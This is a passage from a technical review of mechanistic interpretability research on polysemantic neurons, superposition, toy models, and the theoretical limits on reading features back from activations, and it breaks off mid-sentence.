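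Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for RMSProp (a related optimiser that also rescales each weight's step) and about 3 for gradient descent. The models trained by gradient descent performed worse, which weakens that comparison. But they also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, and it removed the extreme values without hurting performance. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) adds a smaller piece of evidence. It raised the constant that Adam adds to its divisor from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which brings the steps closer to plain gradient descent, and the kurtosis grew more slowly. Together, these results make a strong case that Adam contributes to the extreme values.

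However, a special axis isn't necessarily meaningful. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the extreme coordinates don't correspond to anything in the input, because the same coordinates are large whatever the text. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A monosemantic neuron responds to one property, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known example from earlier work on image models, a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. In a language model with 70 million parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in an early layer that fires on "factors" in "prime factors", at the end of "International Coven", and on many other fragments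 with nothing obvious in common.

Whether two concepts are unrelated is partly a judgement. One neuron in the same study seemed to detect the names of hockey players, but on a wider range of text it looked more like a neuron for Canada. Someone who saw it fire on a goaltender and a Canadian city could easily have called it polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron that seems to respond to two concepts may only be responding to a word they share, such as "bank".

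Counts of polysemantic neurons have the same problems. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to each class of text, and finds that more than 60% of the neurons selected for positive film reviews in the IMDB dataset are also selected for negative ones. This overlap is weak evidence that the neurons respond to unrelated properties, because positive and negative reviews use mostly the same words, and two random selections of 30% would share about 30% of their neurons anyway.

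### Rotation

The simplest way to make neurons polysemantic is to rotate the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with h₁ equal to the value f₁ of a feature for French text and h₂ equal to the value f₂ of a feature for dogs. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

h₁′ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

h₂′ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

French text without dogs now produces (0.71, 0.71), and a dog in English text produces (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the rotation loses no information, because the features lie along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still perpendicular, and the inner product of h′ with each direction gives that feature's value exactly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and do not treat polysemantic neurons as sufficient evidence of it.

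Rotation is a natural explanation for mixed coordinates in the residual stream. ReLU neurons are different because they cannot output negative values, such as the −0.71 in this example, but they can still mix features reversibly. If f₁ and f₂ are never negative, a ReLU layer can output (f₁ + 0.5f₂, 0.5f₁ + f₂). Both neurons are polysemantic, and a linear read-out recovers both features exactly, although their directions are no longer perpendicular.

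### Shortage and accident

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is a shortage of dimensions. A layer with more features than neurons has to put several features on some of them, which *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses as a division of limited capacity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that features can also come to share a neuron by accident, even when the network has plenty of neurons for all of them.

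Their earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this happens in a small network that must reproduce d features from m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as d. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with a value of 1. Feature i writes to the hidden neurons along wᵢ, and the network's estimate of it is ReLU(wᵢ·h). The loss is the sum over all features of

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁

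where j runs over the other features. The first term is zero when the network reads the active feature as 1. The middle term penalises positive estimates of features that are absent. The last is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and it favours features that use few neurons. It also makes the neuron axes special, since no non-linearity acts on the hidden layer.

Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which neuron has the largest weight for each feature. The first term makes every weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. A weight therefore grows only if its absolute value exceeds λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²), ignoring constant factors. For example, with λ = 0.01 and ‖wᵢ‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and one of 0.05 shrinks. As the length of wᵢ approaches one, the threshold rises and larger and larger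 weights shrink to zero, until only one neuron has a nonzero weight, usually the one that started with the largest.

Sometimes two features both have large weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature raises the estimate of the other, and the loss pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, wᵢ·wⱼ is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Sharing the neuron then adds nothing to the loss, so both features can stay on it, one with positive activations and the other with negative ones.

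With d features and m neurons, there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of favouring the same neuron, and half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs. We should therefore expect about d²/(4m) polysemantic (shared) neurons. For 256 features, this is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096. The formula was fairly accurate in experiments over this range.

The toy network is far from a language model in several ways. If both features on a shared neuron are active at once, they cancel out and the network detects neither, so the result depends on training inputs with only one feature each. One reader of the write-up predicted that accidental sharing would mostly disappear if features often occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do, which seems right, but they had not tested how rarely features must occur together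 for the sharing to persist. Also, a neuron's output after a ReLU is never negative, so two features can't share it by using opposite signs. It would need some other way to keep the features apart, such as context.

Other work supports the general idea that chance at the start of training affects the outcome. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports accidental sharing caused by noise in the neurons as well as by the penalty. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), starting the neurons with negative biases made them about as monosemantic as the best penalty on activations did, with a lower loss. Since this changes only the starting point, at least some of the polysemantic neurons in the comparison were avoidable.

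### Telling the causes apart

Knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to establish why it responds. The three causes imply different things about the rest of the layer, and about what happens when researchers change its width or retrain it.

| | Rotation | Shortage | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | At most m | More than m | At most m |
| Feature directions | Perpendicular, but not along the axes | Overlapping | Along the axes, with some axes shared |
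| Can a rotation give each feature its own neuron? | Yes | No | No |
| A wider layer | Does not help by itself | Removes the cause once m reaches d | Helps slowly: in the toy network, doubling m halves the number of shared neurons |
| A new random start | Changes the mixture, if the axes are not privileged | Leaves some sharing in place | Changes which features share a neuron |

The accident column describes the toy network, and real cases may not fit it as neatly. Several causes can also operate in the same layer. The larger difficulty is that most of these tests require the features, which researchers know in a toy network but usually not in a language model. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether researchers can ever tell accidental sharing from necessary sharing using only the final weights.

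When two features share a neuron by accident, the write-up suggests copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. This would be an imperfect test of whether the sharing was accidental, because a layer that was short of neurons would probably use an extra one too.

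### Searching for single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons using sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts a property. Comparing its accuracy with that of larger probes suggests how many neurons the property involves. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

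The best candidates for monosemantic neurons respond to the overall kind of text and are mostly in the middle layers. One neuron fires on the keyword "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. Another fires on French. Fixing the French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected the loss on other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

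The large model might spread the work over several French neurons, or it might infer the language from the words themselves. In either case, a neuron can detect a property very well and still contribute very little to the network's use of it. The number of neurons also rises from about 12,000 to 524,000, roughly in line with the fall in the effect, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

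The early layers are different. For 21 compound words, such as "social security", the researchers found many neurons that responded to the two words together but not to either one with a different partner. On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Even so, the summed activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. A probe can also need several neurons when each has one clear meaning. For example, a network could detect a living female footballer by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football".

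Even with a very accurate probe, it is hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (combining missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the times it fired. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text. Ruling out every rare exception would require searching billions of tokens.

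### Patterns in the strongest activations

A much quicker way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they share, but this can mislead. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the neuron that fires on "prime factors" came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only these examples would have thought the neuron had one very specific meaning.

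Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more general problem. They passed 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an earlier language model, and recorded the 768-coordinate vector that summarises each sentence after the last layer. For randomly chosen coordinates, which they call neurons, they took the ten sentences with the highest values in one dataset. They did the same for random directions, and also drew some sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing which sets had been drawn at random.

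Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). So the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences, but random directions produced them about as often as neurons did.

The patterns also changed with the dataset. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events with dates, and in novels they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

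The main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, even if the direction as a whole encodes nothing simple. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the group at the far end changes with the dataset. Some directions did have a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs.

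The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of BERT's residual stream after a final normalisation. No elementwise non-linearity favours the axes there, so the similar scores are roughly what we would expect from the rotation argument. Neurons inside the feedforward blocks might do better in the same comparison, so the experiment does not show that neurons in general are no better than random directions.

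The result undermines attempts to infer a neuron's meaning from a pattern in its top examples. If 82% of random directions pass a test, passing it is almost no evidence that a neuron is special. Top examples are still a good source of hypotheses, but a researcher needs to test those hypotheses against random directions from the same layer, on other datasets, and over the neuron's whole range of activations. The evidence that the French neuron represents French comes from its activations across many kinds of text and from the fact that predictions of French text got worse when the researchers removed it.

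## Superposition: more features than dimensions

An activation space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer encodes more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and a read-out along one of these also picks up other active features, an error called interference. Superposition is the idea that networks encode more features than they have dimensions, with some interference as a result.

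In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues use the term for any representation with more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a stricter definition with two clauses. A set of features is in superposition if

- the direction of each feature has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
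- a single read-out recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a stated tolerance ε.

The first clause excludes the rotated features of the previous section, because their directions stay perpendicular. The second excludes features that overlap too much to be recovered. For example, if ten features share the same direction, a read-out cannot separate the active one from the rest.

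The first clause is easy to meet, since two directions in a trained network are almost never exactly perpendicular. Two features written along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) meet it, even though two dimensions are enough to give them perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues separate such cases from a real surplus of features by counting the recoverable features per dimension, for a stated tolerance and class of read-outs. Only a value above 1 means the layer holds more features than perpendicular directions would allow.

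### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one coordinate. Let f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently, and let h = f₁ − f₂. The two directions are +1 and −1, so they overlap as much as two directions can. The read-out estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Estimates of f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
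| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p², and its variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.99 at p = 0.01, 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0.5.

The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. Its R² is 0.5 for every p, because each feature contributes half of the variance of h however rare the two features are. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, because a non-linear read-out meets the tolerance but no linear one does.

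A classifier that labels f₁ active whenever h exceeds 0.5 makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU read-out, because applying a cut-off is a non-linear step. A linear probe can therefore perform much better on such features when it predicts a label than when it predicts a value, so a researcher who fitted a linear regression to h might conclude that the layer encodes f₁ poorly.

Sharing the coordinate is useful only if it also gives a lower error than storing f₁ alone and always answering 0 for f₂. The total squared error is 2p² for sharing and p for storing f₁ alone. At p = 0.01 these are 0.0002 and 0.01, so the error from sharing is 50 times smaller, and it remains smaller as long as p is below 1/2. Always answering with the average of f₂ instead of 0 would lower the error of storing f₁ alone to p(1 − p), and sharing would then be better only for p below 1/3.

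### Three features in a plane

Now suppose two coordinates hold three nonnegative features along unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two of these vectors is −1/2. The read-out takes the inner product of h with each vector and applies ReLU.

If only the first feature is active, with value t, the inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU removes the negative ones, so recovery is exact for any t. If the first two features both have value t, the estimates are t/2, t/2 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their values. If all three have value t, their contributions cancel and h = 0, the same activation as when no feature is active, so no read-out can distinguish the two inputs.

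When two features are active, the correct values can still be recovered from the activation h, but the read-out returns the wrong ones. Adding the same amount to all three features never changes h, so h determines their values up to a shared amount. If at least one feature is always absent, the smallest value is 0, which determines the shared amount. A better read-out subtracts the smallest of the three inner products from all of them and multiplies the results by 2/3. When two features are active with value t, the inner products t/2, t/2 and −t become t, t and 0.

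### The toy model

These examples show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small network that learns to reproduce its input:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

The input f lists the values of d features, and column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ. The model uses W both to write the features and to read them back. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. The data are artificial because the experiment requires known features.

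Without the final ReLU, the network represents the m most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest, no matter how sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. In one experiment, the network has five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. If all features are active on every input, the network again keeps only the top five. As the features become sparser, it starts to represent less important ones as well, first in opposite pairs like f₁ − f₂ and later in other arrangements. When the features are sparse enough, even the most important ones share their dimensions.

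Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss by the number of active features. If each of the 20 features is active on 1% of inputs, about 91% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. On these inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference without raising the loss, as in the triangle, and a negative bias can remove small amounts of positive interference. In the network without the ReLU, interference of either sign raises the loss, so representing more than m features never lowers it overall.

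A feature can therefore end up with its own dimension, share one or disappear. To find out when each happens, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one coordinate, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The example with f₁ − f₂ gives a simplified version of their diagram. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, then

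- dropping the second feature costs Ip,
- dropping the first costs p, and
- sharing costs (1 + I)p².

When two features are equally important, sharing a coordinate gives the lowest loss for p below 1/2. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing gives the lowest loss only for p below 1/11, and above that the loss is lowest when the coordinate represents only the more important feature. At the boundary, the best weight for the less important feature jumps between 0 and full size. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of jump in the exact losses for their own data and in trained networks, and call it a phase change.

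### Polygons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, the trained directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. Each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in a triangle scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In networks with 400 features and 30 coordinates, the scores clustered at these fractions and at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted). The features seem to form small groups in perpendicular subspaces, so each interferes with only a few others.

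Some of these shapes also produce positive interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have an inner product of 0.31, so a feature with value 1 produces an estimate of 0.31 for each neighbour. The network could cancel this by increasing the directions' squared length to 1.45 and setting the bias to −0.45. The estimates would then be 1 for the active feature and 0 for its neighbours, but a feature with value 0.5 would be estimated as 0.28. Removing all the interference therefore reduces accuracy on small values, and the trained networks end up with a slight negative bias.

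Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is at least partly specific to their model. Even within that model, it changes when the features differ. If one of the five features in a pentagon becomes rarer, the others move towards it, and beyond some point the network drops it and arranges the remaining four as two opposite pairs. The more general result, that sparse features share dimensions, holds across the variants of the model they tested. As sparsity increases, networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer go from representing one feature per neuron to representing several. Others learn to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, so networks can compute with features that share dimensions as well as store them.

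### How much overlap is unavoidable

For d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the total squared overlap has a lower bound:

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. To prove it, put all the inner products in the d × d matrix WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions span at most m dimensions. The sum of their squares is therefore at least d²/m, the value it takes when m eigenvalues are equal. This sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, and subtracting the d diagonal entries gives the bound.

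For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two others at 72 degrees, with squared inner products of 0.095 each, and two at 144 degrees, with 0.655 each. These add up to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in total, so no five directions in a plane can overlap less.

When d is much larger than m, the bound implies an average squared overlap of about 1/m. In a layer with 1,000 coordinates, the typical overlap can be as low as 0.03, even with a million features, so wide layers are much better suited to superposition than the small examples suggest.

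The error caused by overlap depends on the read-out and the features. Suppose the five features of the pentagon are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a linear read-out estimates each one by taking the inner product of h with its direction. The mean squared error is 1.5 times the variance, which gives an R² of −0.5, worse than always predicting the average. Multiplying the inner products by 0.4 (and adding the right constants) raises the R² to 0.4, the best a linear read-out can do here. In general, the R² values of uncorrelated features under any linear read-out of m coordinates sum to at most m. Recovering many more than m features accurately therefore requires a non-linear read-out or correlated features.

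Correlation can even make interference useful. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value f, and a layer writes both along one coordinate with weight 0.71, so the coordinate's value is h = 1.41f. Multiplying h by 0.71 gives f. Half of this estimate comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature, so without the interference the estimate would be f/2. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because a linear read-out is enough to recover the features.

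In a more realistic case, the toy model's features are 10,000 common words, and its training data record which of them appear in passages from Wikipedia. With few coordinates, or with weight decay, the network places words that occur together along similar directions. "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas", and the ReLU removes much of the interference that does not help. The directions for some groups of words, such as the months, form a circle. Weight decay favours these arrangements because they need less total weight. Filtering out interference takes about d units of squared length in total, one for each feature, while a purely linear solution needs only m, the number of coordinates.

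### Evidence from trained networks

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that identify compound words reliably only in combination. These neurons are among the more direct signs of superposition in a language model, since we would expect them if many word pairs shared a smaller number of neurons. But the researchers studied only 21 compounds, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer, so the result does not show that the layer holds more features than it has neurons.

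Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested what superposition implies about how the loss falls as models get wider. They first trained the toy model on features of different frequencies, using weight decay to control how many it represents. When the model represents only the most frequent features, the loss comes from the ones it drops. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When the model represents all the features, the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps and falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

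Liu and colleagues fitted loss as C/m^a plus a constant, where m is model width, for four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04. Token frequencies in text follow a power law with α close to 1, and for that α the toy model without superposition predicts that loss falls much more slowly as width grows. The fit therefore clearly favours superposition.

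The evidence is still indirect because wider models in these families are also deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the part of the loss that depends on depth shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention an older theory that predicts a 1/m law for a different reason, the averaging of many noisy copies of the same computation, but they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

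Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the matrix that converts the last activation into token scores, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap roughly follows 1/m. But with more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand coordinates, overlap is unavoidable, and random vectors would show the same trend. The measurements therefore provide little evidence about the intermediate layers, where most interpretability researchers look for features.

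Experiments with adversarial examples manipulate the overlap directly. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that its true class stays the same, yet the network's answer changes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to identify which class has the most evidence in the input, using fewer coordinates than classes. Because the class directions overlap, an attacker can change one class's score by slightly altering the evidence for unrelated classes.

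The overlaps predict the most effective small attack, and a gradient-based search found attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this prediction. In a linear network, this agreement mainly confirms that the search works, so the controls are more convincing. When the network had as many coordinates as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any attack size tested. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs unchanged.

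They also placed a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. For each attack, they compared its effect on classes other than its source and target with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two coordinates and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that hold 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

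These experiments show that overlap can cause vulnerability, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is the only cause. Attacks also succeed against the transformers with ten coordinates for ten classes, so we can't infer superposition from vulnerability alone.

If overlap between features were the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples, training a network on such examples should reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated that this training reduced the number of features by up to 60% on ten-class problems but increased it by up to 100% on two-class problems.

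### Counting features above the width

None of these studies shows by direct count that a read-out recovers more than m features from a layer to a stated tolerance. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers such as the widely used ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 coordinates. In the experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, classifiers using 20 coordinates distinguished the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for those using 100 coordinates.

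We can convert these accuracies into R² by treating each class as a feature that equals 1 on 1% of images, and the network's answer as a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. The average R² is then about 0.32 with 20 coordinates and 0.40 with 100. A linear read-out of 20 coordinates could average at most about 0.20, so combining overlapping directions with a non-linear choice of the highest score recovers more. But 0.32 is still far too low to call the classes recovered. Most of the error probably comes from images that the network cannot recognise at any width.

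Classes are also an unusually easy case, because every image belongs to exactly one. If classes have different directions on a circle, each direction has a larger inner product with itself than with any other, so without noise two coordinates could distinguish any number of classes. In a language model, many features can be active at once. Representing more mutually exclusive classes than dimensions does not show that a layer could distinguish features that are active together.

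Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of features in a language model from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They compute each latent's share qᵢ of the total latent activity and take exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ). The result is 100 if 100 latents are equally active, and lower if a few dominate. In toy models with 20 features and five dimensions, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the weights.

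For one feedforward layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues report both 5,600 and 10,000 features, or roughly 11 and 20 times the layer's width. The estimate depends on the size of the dictionary, and in one test with a weak sparsity penalty it kept rising as the dictionary grew. They therefore recommend using it to compare networks rather than as a literal count. The estimate also does not measure whether each latent recovers a feature, so it cannot establish the second clause of the definition.

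The same measure stayed at or below the width in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the activations to fewer than about 12 coordinates for reversing or 10 for sorting, the networks got worse at the task instead of packing more features into each dimension. They suggest this is probably because the features in these tasks are not sparse.

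## Sparsity and the cost of reading features back

Suppose a researcher knows the direction of every feature in a layer and wants the features' values on one input. If the activation h is the sum of the d feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value, then each of h's m coordinates gives one equation in d unknowns. If d is larger than m, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of values produce the same h. Sparsity helps because almost all of these sets have too many active features. If at most k features can be active, there may be only one set left. How large m must be depends on the method used to read the values, and on whether it has to work for every input or only for most.

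### Room for many directions

Only m directions in m dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so. Set each coordinate of each direction at random to +1/√m or −1/√m. Every direction then has length one, and the inner product of two directions is an average of m random signs, typically about 1/√m in size. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), it exceeds μ in absolute value with a probability of at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so a set of d directions with no overlap above μ exists whenever

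m > 4 ln d / μ²

A million directions with overlaps of at most 0.1 therefore fit in about 5,500 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions makes room for a trillion.

But sums of directions may not be decodable even when each pair overlaps only slightly. If 20 features with value 1 are active and each overlaps a given direction by 0.1, the interference along that direction can reach 2, twice what the direction's own feature would contribute. Directions can also cancel. In m dimensions, m + 1 directions can always be placed symmetrically, so that every pair has an inner product of −1/m and they sum to zero. The triangle in the previous section is the case m = 2. With m = 1,000, the overlaps are only 0.001 in magnitude, yet activating all 1,001 features equally gives the same activation as activating none.

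A linear read-out doesn't require small overlaps between the writing directions either. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, a and b, and add a large shared part to each direction. For example, feature i could have the writing direction wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and the read-out vᵢ = cᵢ + 3b. Any two writing directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but a linear read-out still works because vᵢ·wᵢ is close to 1 and vᵢ·wⱼ is close to 0. If all the vectors must have lengths close to one, this construction is impossible, and accurate linear read-outs require nearly perpendicular writing directions.

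### When only one set of values fits

If at most k features are active, their values are unique when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the weights are zero. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives this as a known result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It holds because if two different inputs with at most k active features each produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero, which the condition rules out. Conversely, if a weighted sum of 2k directions is zero and the weights are not all zero, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different inputs that produce the same activation.

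In the triangle, any two directions are independent, so the condition holds for k = 1. It fails for k = 2 because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so setting the first two features to 1 gives the same activation as setting the third to −1.

If features cannot be negative, the second of these inputs is impossible. Two different nonnegative inputs, each with at most k active features, can produce the same activation only if some nontrivial weighted sum of the directions, with at most k positive and at most k negative weights, equals zero. For the triangle's directions, the three weights in any such sum must be equal, so one of the inputs would need all three features active. This is why the values could be recovered for k = 2 in the previous section, even though this code fails the general condition. The opposite pair +1 and −1 fails the condition even for k = 1, since h = 1 could mean f₁ = 1 or f₂ = −1, but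 requiring nonnegative values rules out the second possibility.

Banning negative feature values doesn't make every code readable. The directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1) satisfy w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = 0, which has two positive weights and one negative. The first two features, each with value 1, therefore produce the same vector as the third alone with value 1.

### Finding the values

Knowing that the values are unique does not provide a practical way to find them. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, too many to try, and finding the sparsest solution is computationally intractable in general. Among all the solutions that reproduce h, compressed sensing picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute feature values, rather than the one with the fewest active features. Linear programming can find this solution efficiently.

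Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and h = (0.71, 0.71). Setting the third feature to 1 reproduces h with feature values that sum to 1. Setting the first two to 0.71 each also reproduces h, but the sum is about 1.4, so the method picks the sparser solution.

The method is guaranteed to work if the directions satisfy restricted isometry, a stronger version of the uniqueness condition. This requires any weighted sum of a few directions to have roughly the length it would have if those directions were perpendicular. Candès, Romberg and Tao, among others, showed in 2006 that a width m on the order of k log(d/k) is enough to recover exactly every input with at most k active features. Shi and colleagues point out that suitable random directions meet the condition, but that a trained network's directions need checking.

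### The price of a fixed linear map

Sparse optimisation solves a new problem for every activation, whereas a linear read-out applies the same vectors vᵢ each time. The linear read-out is simpler but needs a wider layer. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for a linear map to recover each feature with an error below ε, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

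A width on the order of k² log d is sufficient. If each feature is read out along its own direction and every overlap is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε even when the interference from all k active features has the same sign. Substituting μ = ε/k into the earlier formula gives m > 4k² ln d / ε². The width grows with k² because it depends on the inverse square of the permitted overlap, which shrinks as 1/k.

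Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions and read-outs could do much better. The inner products vᵢ·wⱼ form a d × d matrix of rank at most m. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and by a theorem of Noga Alon, the other entries of such a matrix can all be very small only if its rank is high. So if m is too small, every group of d/(4k + 1) features contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some read-out has at least 2k overlaps of this size, at least k of which share a sign. An input that activates k features whose overlaps share a sign moves that read-out's estimate by more than ε.

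The resulting lower bound is on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k). It applies when ε exceeds k^(3/2)√5/√d, which is 0.2 for a million features with 20 active. For yes-or-no features, an error of 0.5 or more could make an active feature look inactive, so at this scale the theorem covers tolerances between 0.2 and 0.5.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the read-out does not improve the rate. A version of the bound for yes-or-no features assumes only that a threshold on vᵢ·h separates cases where feature i is active from cases where it is inactive, and a ReLU can't separate cases that no threshold separates. The ReLU lowered the average error in the previous section's examples, but this bound concerns the worst combination of active features.

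With d = 1,000,000 and k = 20, k ln(d/k) is about 220, k² ln d is about 5,500, and the lower bound's formula gives about 1,400. All three figures omit constants, which can be large, so they show how the requirements grow rather than how wide a real layer must be.

### From every input to most inputs

The worst case requires the interference from all the active features to have the same sign. If the signs are random, most of it cancels, and k terms of size 1/√m add up to about √(k/m) instead of k/√m. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. It fixes which k features are active, draws all d directions at random and reads each feature along its own direction. Without noise, every estimate is within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

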